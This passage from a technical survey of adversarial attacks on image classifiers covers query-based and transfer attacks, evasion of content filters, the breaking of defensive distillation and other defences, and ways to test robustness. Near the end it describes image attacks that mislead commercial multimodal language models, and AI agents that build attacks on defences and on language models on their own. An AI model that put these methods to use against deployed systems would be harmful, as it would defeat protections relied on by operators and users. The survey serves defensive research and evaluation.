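4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel by a small amount λ in the direction that most changes the substitute's score for the recorded label. In symbols, the new image is x + λ · sign(∂F_label/∂x), where F_label is that score.
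5. Send the new images to the target for labels, add them to the collection and retrain. Repeat for several rounds.
6. Run a white-box attack on the substitute and send the resulting adversarial examples to the target.

Step 4 concentrates the queries where the substitute's output changes quickly, which helps it learn where the target switches from one label to another. When Papernot and colleagues queried with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn. The last step relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

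This attack was tested on models hosted by three companies, using the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. The number of images doubles each round, so 100 starting images require 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

| Host | Substitute | Queries | Adversarial examples misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network, from 100 digits drawn on a trackpad | 6,400 | 78.72% |
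| MetaMind | Neural network, from 150 images in the standard test set | 9,600 (by the same doubling) | 84.24% |
| Amazon | Linear classifier | 800 | 96.19% |
| Amazon | Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% |
| Google | Linear classifier | 800 | 88.94% |
| Google | Neural network | 6,400 | 97.17% |

The substitutes didn't need to be good classifiers. The two used against MetaMind classified only 67.00% and 81.20% of ordinary test digits correctly. The attacker also didn't need to know what kind of model the target was. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a companion paper, notes that Google had not disclosed how its service trained models. Papernot and colleagues reduced the queries from 6,400 to 2,000, with little or no loss of success, by randomly choosing which images to extend in later rounds and alternating the direction of the step.

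The researchers uploaded the standard digit images to Amazon's and Google's services, had each train a classifier, and then attacked that classifier. The results are often cited as attacks on Amazon and Google, which makes them sound more alarming than they were. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers trained the Google service on their own data, whereas Google's Cloud Vision was ready-made. The success rates also include digits that the models would have got wrong anyway, about 8% for Amazon and Google, and a change of 0.3 is large. At the same ε, 64% to 69% of the adversarial traffic-sign images transferred to a network on the researchers' own machine. The experiments do establish that hiding a model's parameters and training data isn't enough to protect it.

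### When do adversarial examples transfer?

The substitute's architecture seems to affect transfer more than Papernot and colleagues concluded. They described the effect as limited, but in one of their comparisons, the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76% across nine substitutes. The three lowest rates came from the three substitutes without convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image and are standard in image networks. An attacker who knows that the target classifies images can easily choose a substitute that has these layers.

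They tried to explain transfer by comparing the signs of the models' gradients. If two models' gradients have the same signs at some input, the fast gradient sign method makes the same change for both. Across 10,000 digits, the signs for substitute and target agreed much more often than expected by chance, particularly for pixels in the middle of the image, where the digit is. Every substitute passed a standard test for correlation by a wide margin. But the strength of the correlation predicted the transfer rate poorly, since the substitute with the highest score had a transfer rate of 61% and the one with the lowest had 76%.

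It was also unclear whether the method would work on anything harder than digits. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) pointed out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that nobody had shown that substitutes trained on synthetic queries could handle varied photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10 or in ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

Attackers today can often download capable image models to use as substitutes instead of training their own. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, attacked commercial language models that accept images. They first covered up parts of a picture and asked an openly available model to describe what was left. They allowed larger pixel changes in the regions where covering changed the description a lot. They then computed the changes on a group of open models at once, so that the altered picture would resemble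 a different, chosen picture to all of them. The attack succeeded if the commercial model described the chosen picture instead of the real one. Against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate reached 93% when the attacker prepared the attack without querying the target, and 97% when the attacker could query it first.

Those are the best results, and other attacks transfer less well. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both pictures and captions and asked models whether the two matched. An existing attack called SGA succeeded about 69% of the time against the small GPT-4.1 models, Nano and Mini, but 33% and 47% against their GPT-5 counterparts. The newer models may be more robust, or they may differ more from the older open model on which the researchers computed the attack.

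### Using nothing but the label

An attacker who sees only the target's labels can also attack it without a substitute. Lowd and Meek did this to linear spam filters in 2005, finding the threshold by repeated halving. This is harder with a neural network because the boundary between two labels curves through thousands of dimensions.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it closer to the original. Each step combines a small random sideways move, which keeps the distance to the original the same, with a small move towards the original. The attacker keeps the new image if the model still gives a wrong label and discards it otherwise. The attack adjusts the size of the sideways moves so that about half of them succeed. The final changes were about as small as those from the best gradient-based attacks,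 but the search took around 1.2 million queries per image on one ImageNet network. Far fewer queries were enough if the attacker only needed a change that was hard to notice.

They also used it on two commercial Clarifai models that recognised brands and celebrities. Clarifai had trained the models itself, so this test was closer to a real attack than those on Amazon and Google. The attack succeeded on the images shown, but most needed much larger changes than images used against the ImageNet networks, and some had noticeable noise.

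Much of the Boundary Attack's cost comes from throwing away its failed moves. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used them to estimate the gradient. At a point on the boundary, the attacker sends B slightly altered copies, each moved in a random direction u_b, and records φ_b = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimate is the average

(1/B) · Σ φ_b · u_b.

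The attacker adds the tested directions together, counting those that lead to a wrong label as positive and the others as negative. Components unrelated to the boundary mostly cancel, leaving a direction that points across it. The attacker takes a step in this direction, returns to the boundary by binary search, and starts again. On CIFAR-10, about 70% of the altered images were within 8/255 of the original in every pixel after 1,000 queries, a rate that the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match. Forcing a particular wrong label on ImageNet remained hard. After 20,000 queries, the median change was 0.091 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.007 for an untargeted attack.

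Later attacks needed fewer and fewer queries. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), some refined the estimate of the boundary's direction, while others measured the distance to the boundary along different lines to find a shorter route. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) combines the second method with gradients from a substitute model, so transfer attacks and query attacks are no longer clearly separate.

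The number of queries may be the wrong thing to count, however. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, considered someone trying to get a banned image past a website's filter. Each query that the filter flags as banned may cost the attacker an account, while a harmless upload costs almost nothing. They measured both kinds on an ImageNet network, treating the original label as the banned one:

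| Attack | Distance | Median queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 84% |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 74% |

Even RayS, the attack with the fewest flagged queries, would have set off the filter 244 times for one image. An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more harmless ones. To locate the boundary among 1,000 positions along a line, repeated halving takes ten queries, of which perhaps five are flagged. Starting at the harmless end and moving one position at a time may take hundreds of queries, but only the last is flagged. Variants based on this idea reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some needed far more harmless queries, with the L2 version of HopSkipJump needing 350 to 1,400 times as many. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) later adapted the search to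 any relative weighting of flagged and harmless queries.

### Objects in front of a camera

All these attacks assume that the attacker can set the exact value of each feature, which someone trying to fool a car's camera can't do. Papernot and colleagues altered a digital picture of a stop sign so that a network labelled it a yield sign, and suggested that stickers or paint might do the same to a real sign. Such a change has to survive printing and still work from different distances and angles and in different light.

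Attackers usually account for changes in viewpoint and lighting by including them in the search. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) chose the change that gave the wrong label the highest average score over many random rotations, scalings and lighting conditions. They used this method to make a 3D-printed turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled a rifle from most viewpoints. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames they tested.

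Those stickers are plainly visible, but they were designed to look like ordinary vandalism. An attacker who alters a physical object has to avoid making passers-by suspicious, and L2 or L∞ distance is a poor measure of how suspicious a change looks.

### Programs that still have to run

Malware and the packets used in a network break-in must still work after an attacker alters them, and changing a random byte may stop a program from running. But the change can be large, because nobody looks at code the way they look at a photograph.

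Papernot and colleagues had suggested that changing few features would make attacks on malware detectors easier. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, adapted the saliency-map approach to Android apps. Each feature was a 1 or a 0 for whether an app had some property, such as requesting a permission. To keep the app working, the attack never removed features, and it added only those that a developer can insert by editing the manifest, a file in which an app declares what it needs. These restrictions ruled out many changes that might have been more effective.

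A gradient may show that certain feature values would fool the detector, but there may be no working program with those values. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) treated this problem more generally in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They required an attacker to specify four things: which edits to the program are available, how they preserve its behaviour, why the result would look plausible to a person, and which kinds of automatic clean-up the edits would survive. An edit may also change features the attacker didn't mean to touch. For example, code added to introduce one feature also brings in any other features it contains.

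In their own attack, they took pieces of code from harmless apps and inserted them into malware, behind conditions that are never true when the app runs but are hard for an analyst's tools to rule out. They chose pieces by their total effect on the detector's score, including the effect of any unwanted features. This produced working evasive apps in minutes, even against a detector designed to resist evasion. The need to keep the program working therefore makes the search harder, but it isn't much of a defence.

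### Why do adversarial examples exist?

Attackers don't need to know why these attacks work, but an explanation might show whether better training could remove adversarial examples or whether they are unavoidable. Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that no explanation was widely accepted.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many tiny changes add up because networks respond almost linearly to their inputs. Mądry and colleagues found that when only small changes were allowed, the loss was often linear enough for the one-step attack to end up close to where PGD did. This was no longer true when larger changes were allowed, and some successful changes pointed away from the original gradient.

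**Predictive but fragile features.** In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that images contain patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them. To test this, they altered images of dogs, for example, until a network labelled them "cat", then recorded "cat" as the correct label. They did the same for a whole training set, so that nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on this data still did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the small changes must have contained real information about cats. This also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since different networks trained on similar data would learn the same fragile patterns.

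This is probably the most persuasive experiment on the question, because it tests the explanation by changing the data. The explanation doesn't cover every case, though. In a reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

**Geometry in many dimensions.** Perhaps any model that makes a few mistakes must have one close to almost every input. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved a version of this for points spread evenly over a sphere. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of a sphere of radius 1, in a cap around the north pole. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, a point on the equator is about 1.27 from the edge of the cap. In 500 dimensions it is only about 0.10 away, and nearly the whole surface lies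 close to the equator. Errors covering the same area in any other shape would be even closer on average.

The proof is sound, but photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. These tiny changes also don't fool people who classify the same photographs, so the number of dimensions alone can't make vulnerability inevitable.

**Superposition.** The newest explanation comes from research on how networks store information. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. This is called superposition, and it makes the features interfere with one another. For example, if three features are stored in two dimensions at 120 degrees to one another, raising two of them by 0.2 each lowers the reading of the third by 0.2, even though the third feature itself has not changed. Gorton and Lewis argue that an adversarial example does this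 with many features at once, which would explain why the changes look like noise. They regard superposition as at least one cause and possibly the main one.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the more modest claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. That seems right, since the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s had no internal layer in which to pack features together and was still very easy to fool. The paper also suggests that attacks transfer between models because correlations in the data determine how a network arranges its features, so networks trained on similar data should have similar interference.

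The fragile-feature and superposition explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) starts from the finding that adversarial training reduces superposition, and proposes that this happens because the network stops using fragile features and so has fewer features to store. In an artificial dataset where the fragile features were chosen in advance, the network dropped exactly those features. For data without such labels, the evidence is indirect and comes from how many features a network appears to represent and how much they interfere with each other.

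## Why were so many defences broken, and how should one be tested?

Researchers proposed defences against adversarial examples before they had agreed on an explanation for them. In three reviews between 2017 and 2020, other researchers re-tested 32 of these defences and broke 30, at least in part. Typically, a defence stopped the attack its designers had tried, but a better attack could still find adversarial examples. The best-known case is defensive distillation, which Papernot and his co-authors presented at a leading security conference in 2016.

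### Defensive distillation

In ordinary distillation, a developer trains a small network to reproduce the probabilities that a large one outputs. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) instead used two networks of the same size, to make the second less sensitive to small changes in its input.

The method relies on the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns a score zᵢ for each class into a probability:

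Fᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and record the probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities instead of the labels, at the same temperature.
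4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

The 60/40 split shows that this digit looks a lot like a 1, which the label "7" leaves out. Papernot and colleagues hoped that training on this extra information would keep the network from fitting individual images too tightly, so that small changes to those images would change its output less.

They tested the defence with their own saliency-map attack, making 900 attempts on each network. The attack could change up to 112 features of an image.

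| Training temperature | Attack success, handwritten digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation looked strong for several reasons. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, and the protection grew with the temperature. Smaller gradients offered a mechanism. At temperature 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

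The original paper warned that other attacks might still work, but it also said that the defence "does not start an arms race" and that it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt.

### Where the gradient went

Suppose a network trained at temperature 20 gives two classes scores 20 apart. The softmax divides the gap by 20, leaving 1, so the likelier class gets a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Even this modest confidence requires a large gap. When the developer sets the temperature back to 1, the scores stay the same, but the softmax now uses the full gap, and the other class's probability falls to 1/(1 + e²⁰), or about two in a billion.

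With two classes, the rate at which the probability p changes as the gap changes is p(1 − p)/T.

| Temperature | Gap after division | Probability of the other class | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.0098 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 |

The slope is almost five million times smaller in the second row, but the network gives the same label in both rows, and the nearest adversarial example is just as far away.

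At higher temperatures, rounding removes the rest of the gradient. A gap of 200 gives the other class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive value that a 32-bit number can hold. The computer stores zero instead, so an attack that follows this gradient never leaves its starting point.

In Papernot and colleagues' equation, the slopes shrink as the temperature T rises, but only if the scores stay fixed. Training at a high temperature makes the scores larger, which offsets the effect. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sizes of the ten scores for each digit added up to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at temperature 100. Papernot and colleagues had guessed that the smoothness gained in training would remain when the temperature was set back to 1, and noted that this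 step needed more analysis.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack simply by dividing the scores by T before the softmax, which an attacker with white-box access can do on a private copy of the network. This restores the gradient without changing the labels, because dividing every score by the same number preserves their order. With this and some small changes to how the saliency-map attack picks pixels, they got the label they wanted on 96.4% of digits at temperature 100, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled network, so there was no sign that distillation gave any protection. The difference doesn't mean that distillation made things worse, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

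Carlini and Wagner then designed a more general attack, described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In its L2 version, it searches for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen label t, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the score for class i before the softmax. The difference inside f is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. If the target scores 3 and the highest other class scores 8, f is 5, and the search tries to raise the target's score and lower the other. With κ = 0, f stays at zero once the target leads, and from then on the search only shrinks δ. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, so the network misclassifies the adversarial example with high confidence. The constant c balances reaching the target class against keeping δ small, and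 a binary search finds a value that works with little distortion. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which can't leave that range, and searches over w.

Because f uses scores, it still has a slope where the probabilities have flattened out. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on an ordinary digit network. With the tanh method, three versions that used the raw probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of random targets, while the version above succeeded on all of them.

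Carlini and Wagner's attack also never failed on distilled networks, for digits or CIFAR-10, under L0, L2 or L∞. For random targets, distillation raised the average L2 change from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They call this "slightly worse" for the attacker, which understates the CIFAR-10 increase. Still, an L2 change of 0.60 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values alters each by only about 0.01. They also varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 and found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the size of the change needed.

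They also broke the defence without using its gradients. With κ = 40, 100% of the adversarial examples made on an ordinary network transferred to the distilled one. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 had been enough for the same success rate.

Dividing the scores by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. So Papernot and McDaniel's result was probably correct, but it concerned a weak attack. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, mentions a later version of distillation that dealt with the numerical problems. It also notes that the defence can be seen as "gradient masking", a term for defences that deny the attacker a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

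### Thirty broken defences

Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three later reviews. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested methods that try to spot and reject adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined a selection of recent defences from three such conferences.

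| Review | Tested | Broken | Commonest error in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detectors | 10 | Using weak attacks that ignored the detector |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 defences | 6 fully, 1 partly | Mistaking a useless gradient for robustness |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 defences | 13 | Not attacking the complete defence |

The 2018 figure is the best evidence of how common the problem was, because it covers every accepted paper that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, which rules out selecting easy targets. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, but did so before knowing which ones they could break.

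Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know they were there. The most resistant one ran the network many times with random neurons switched off, on the premise that the answers should vary more for an adversarial image than for an ordinary one. It caught 75% of Carlini-Wagner examples on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed against the detector failed. They added its measure of variation to their objective, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The measure used probabilities instead of scores, so the attack ran into the same scaling trouble as attacks on distillation. They then fixed several random versions of the network and searched for a single change to the input that fooled them all, which worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the change had to be about five times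 larger than for an undefended network, but it was still invisible. They considered this detector the only one of the ten not completely broken. A designer who stopped after the first attack would have reported that the defence worked against an informed attacker.

Adding more detectors doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defences and found them not much stronger than the individual defences.

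Athalye and colleagues coined the term **obfuscated gradients** for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. They identified three kinds and a way to get around each.

| Kind | Cause | How the attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step with no usable slope, such as rounding | Run the real step forwards, but compute the gradient as if it were a similar smooth function |
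| Stochastic | Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | A very long chain of computation, such as a loop that cleans up the image | Rewrite the search in other variables, so that the gradient need not pass through the loop |

Thermometer encoding, a defence that shattered the gradient, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A brightness of 0.68 gives the same row, so a small change to the pixel usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues computed a usable gradient by replacing the encoding's abrupt steps with ramps for that calculation only. The designers had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, while a network with adversarial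 training alone kept about 50%. The encoding had made the network easier to fool because the designers had trained the network on examples from an attack that the encoding had weakened.

Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had said that an attack covering many of the random choices was "computationally impossible". Athalye had already made 3D objects that fool a classifier from many angles by averaging the gradient over different views. Averaging it over this defence's random choices in the same way reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

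**Incomplete adaptive attacks.** An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Almost no defence papers tried one in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they examined that year, using only known techniques. In seven cases, part of the solution was to attack the whole defence, or something very close to it, as a single function. One defence computed log(exp(y)), which equals y but makes the gradient numerically unstable. Removing that operation was enough to break the defence.

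Some designers wrongly assumed that all adversarial examples would resemble those produced by existing attacks. One detector added random noise to an image and measured how the scores changed. It could catch images from PGD, the many-step gradient attack, which the network tends to label with suspiciously high confidence. It could also catch images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which tend to be just over a decision boundary, where noise easily moves them back. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a change that would give the attacked image the same scores as an ordinary image from another class. The resulting images always fooled the network, and the detector caught 17% of them, compared with a claimed detection rate of 71.4%. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

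They added that some of these ideas might still improve robustness in another form. The results are hard to dispute because they published their code and the designers of all but one of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked. The designers of the remaining defence did not reply.

### AutoAttack, and why a test gives only a ceiling

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expertise and time, and designers have little incentive to do it well. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without adjusting its settings. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced, runs four attacks:

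- two versions of PGD that set their own step size, starting with large steps and halving them when progress stalls
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest successful change
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradient at all, so that hiding the gradient doesn't stop it

One of the PGD versions uses a loss that is immune to the scaling problem behind defensive distillation. In its basic form, it is

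−(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. If a network multiplies all its scores by 100, the loss is −400/800, which is still −0.5. This was not a precaution against an old mistake. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 defence from 2019 whose gradients were almost all zero, and simply dividing its scores by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

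AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which *no* change within the budget produces an error. An attack can miss such a change where one exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, apart from sampling error. Suppose a model labels all 100 test images correctly, but one attack fools it on 30 of them and another fools it on 30 others. Measured robust accuracy is 70% under each attack alone, but true robust accuracy is at most 40%. A tester should therefore count an image as safe only if it survives every attack, instead of averaging the attacks' success rates.

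Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, shows the lowest known accuracy of each model under attack next to its AutoAttack figure, because a different attack sometimes reduces accuracy further. Designers can also see a fixed test in advance and may keep adjusting a defence until it passes, which improving AutoAttack's four attacks would not prevent.

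### How to test a defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turned the experience of these failures into a checklist. Together with the advice in the reviews, it gives roughly this procedure:

1. **State a claim that someone could refute.** For example, "the model labels at least 60% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when an attacker with full access may change each colour value by up to 8/255". Report accuracy without an attack too, and for a detector, how many ordinary inputs it rejects. In the 2017 review, one type of detector could catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 only by also rejecting 40% of ordinary photographs.
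2. **Assume that the attacker knows the defence.** In cryptography this is Kerckhoffs's principle, after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs: a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. For a randomised defence, the random draws play the part of the key. The attacker may know how the defence makes them, but not how they will come out. Nor should a tester cap the attacker's computing time at some convenient number of steps.
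3. **Build an adaptive attack.** Run the standard attacks, then write a single loss for the entire defence, including any detector or clean-up step. Check that a higher loss really means the attack is closer to success. Smooth over steps that have no slope and average over random ones. If the adaptive attack does worse than a standard one, the fault is in the attack.
4. **Check for hidden gradients.** Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:
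   - A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
   - A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
   - Random changes produce errors where the gradient attack found none.
   - A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
   - The attack sometimes fails even with no budget at all to respect, when it could replace the image with a completely different one.
5. **Find out why the failed attacks failed,** and publish the code so that others can try. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 review had no public code, and Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them.

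The warning signs would have helped with thermometer encoding. The designers' white-box attack left the network with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced it to 67%. An attacker with less information should not do better. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning sign with the noise-based detector, so step 3 is still necessary when step 4 finds no problems.

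Defensive distillation would have failed at step 2, because a tester who assumes that the attacker knows the training temperature will eventually think of dividing the logits by it.

### Can AI agents break defences on their own?

The slowest part of this procedure is the adaptive attack. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that such attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence had needed its own. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether this is still true. It gives an AI agent the paper and code for each of 75 defences, and the agent has to produce adversarial examples that beat the defence, as researchers did by hand in the three reviews.

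In *AutoAdvExBench*, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises but only 37% of those from real research. The exercises can also be a misleading measure of progress. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the newer Opus 4 broke similar shares of them, 75% and 79%, but Sonnet 3.5 broke only 13% of the real defences while Opus 4 broke 30%. Much of the difficulty with real defences seems to come from having to understand untidy research code.

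Even 37% contradicts the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. That figure is for models from 2025, and agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so the current share is probably much higher.

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed attacks on language models with no human involved. They received a library of published attacks and a script for scoring new ones, then repeatedly proposed, wrote and tested improvements. Their white-box attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did significantly worse without the library, so they were mostly building on human work. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates adaptive testing of defences for AI agents. Its attacks had some success against four of the five defences that had nearly stopped a fixed attack.

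Designers can use the same agents to attack a defence before they publish it, which removes the best excuse for skipping step 3. If an agent finds no attack, the result is still only an upper bound on the defence's robustness.

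## Which defences against altered inputs have held up?

Adversarial training has held up better than any other defence supported by testing alone. Certified defences have also held up, because each comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the model's answer. Both protect only against small changes and usually make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Adversarial training

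Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training data low. Mądry and colleagues instead minimised the loss on the worst permitted version of each input:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here E is the average over inputs x and their correct labels y. The attacker tries to solve the maximisation inside the brackets, and the developer the minimisation outside them. If the developer could bring this average close to zero, almost no input would have a permitted change that fools the model.

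Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training loop approximates it with PGD, the many-step gradient attack. For CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, it worked like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Run seven PGD steps of size 2 on each image, keeping θ fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their original labels, and change θ slightly to reduce it.
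4. Discard the altered images and start again with the next batch. The network has changed, so it needs new attacks.

Step 3 treats the attacker's change as fixed, although the worst change will differ slightly once θ is updated. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

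Adversarial training needs a strong inner attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large one-step changes, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of images that this attack produces but had no resistance to PGD. Some small networks that could learn to classify ordinary digits assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD.

In adversarial training, each attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), the ten-step attack now common for CIFAR-10 means each training step takes about nine times as much computation. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs. Mądry and colleagues' network labelled 87.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.2% for the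 same design with ordinary training.

### How robust are the best models?

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the models on RobustBench, the public ranking of defences, with the best ordinary classifiers. These were the most robust models under AutoAttack in July 2026 (CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes):

| Test | Budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of any classifier |
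|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The best CIFAR-10 model still gets about a quarter of images wrong when the attacker may change each colour value by 3% of its range. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under attack, is nevertheless much higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured in 2017. Undefended networks do far worse. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and found that its robust accuracy was 0%.

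The leaderboard is somewhat out of date, because its newest model is from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a model with 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. That model is almost as robust as the leading model, and its ordinary accuracy is about two points higher. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 71.0% robust and 83.9% ordinary accuracy, both well above the leaderboard's best.

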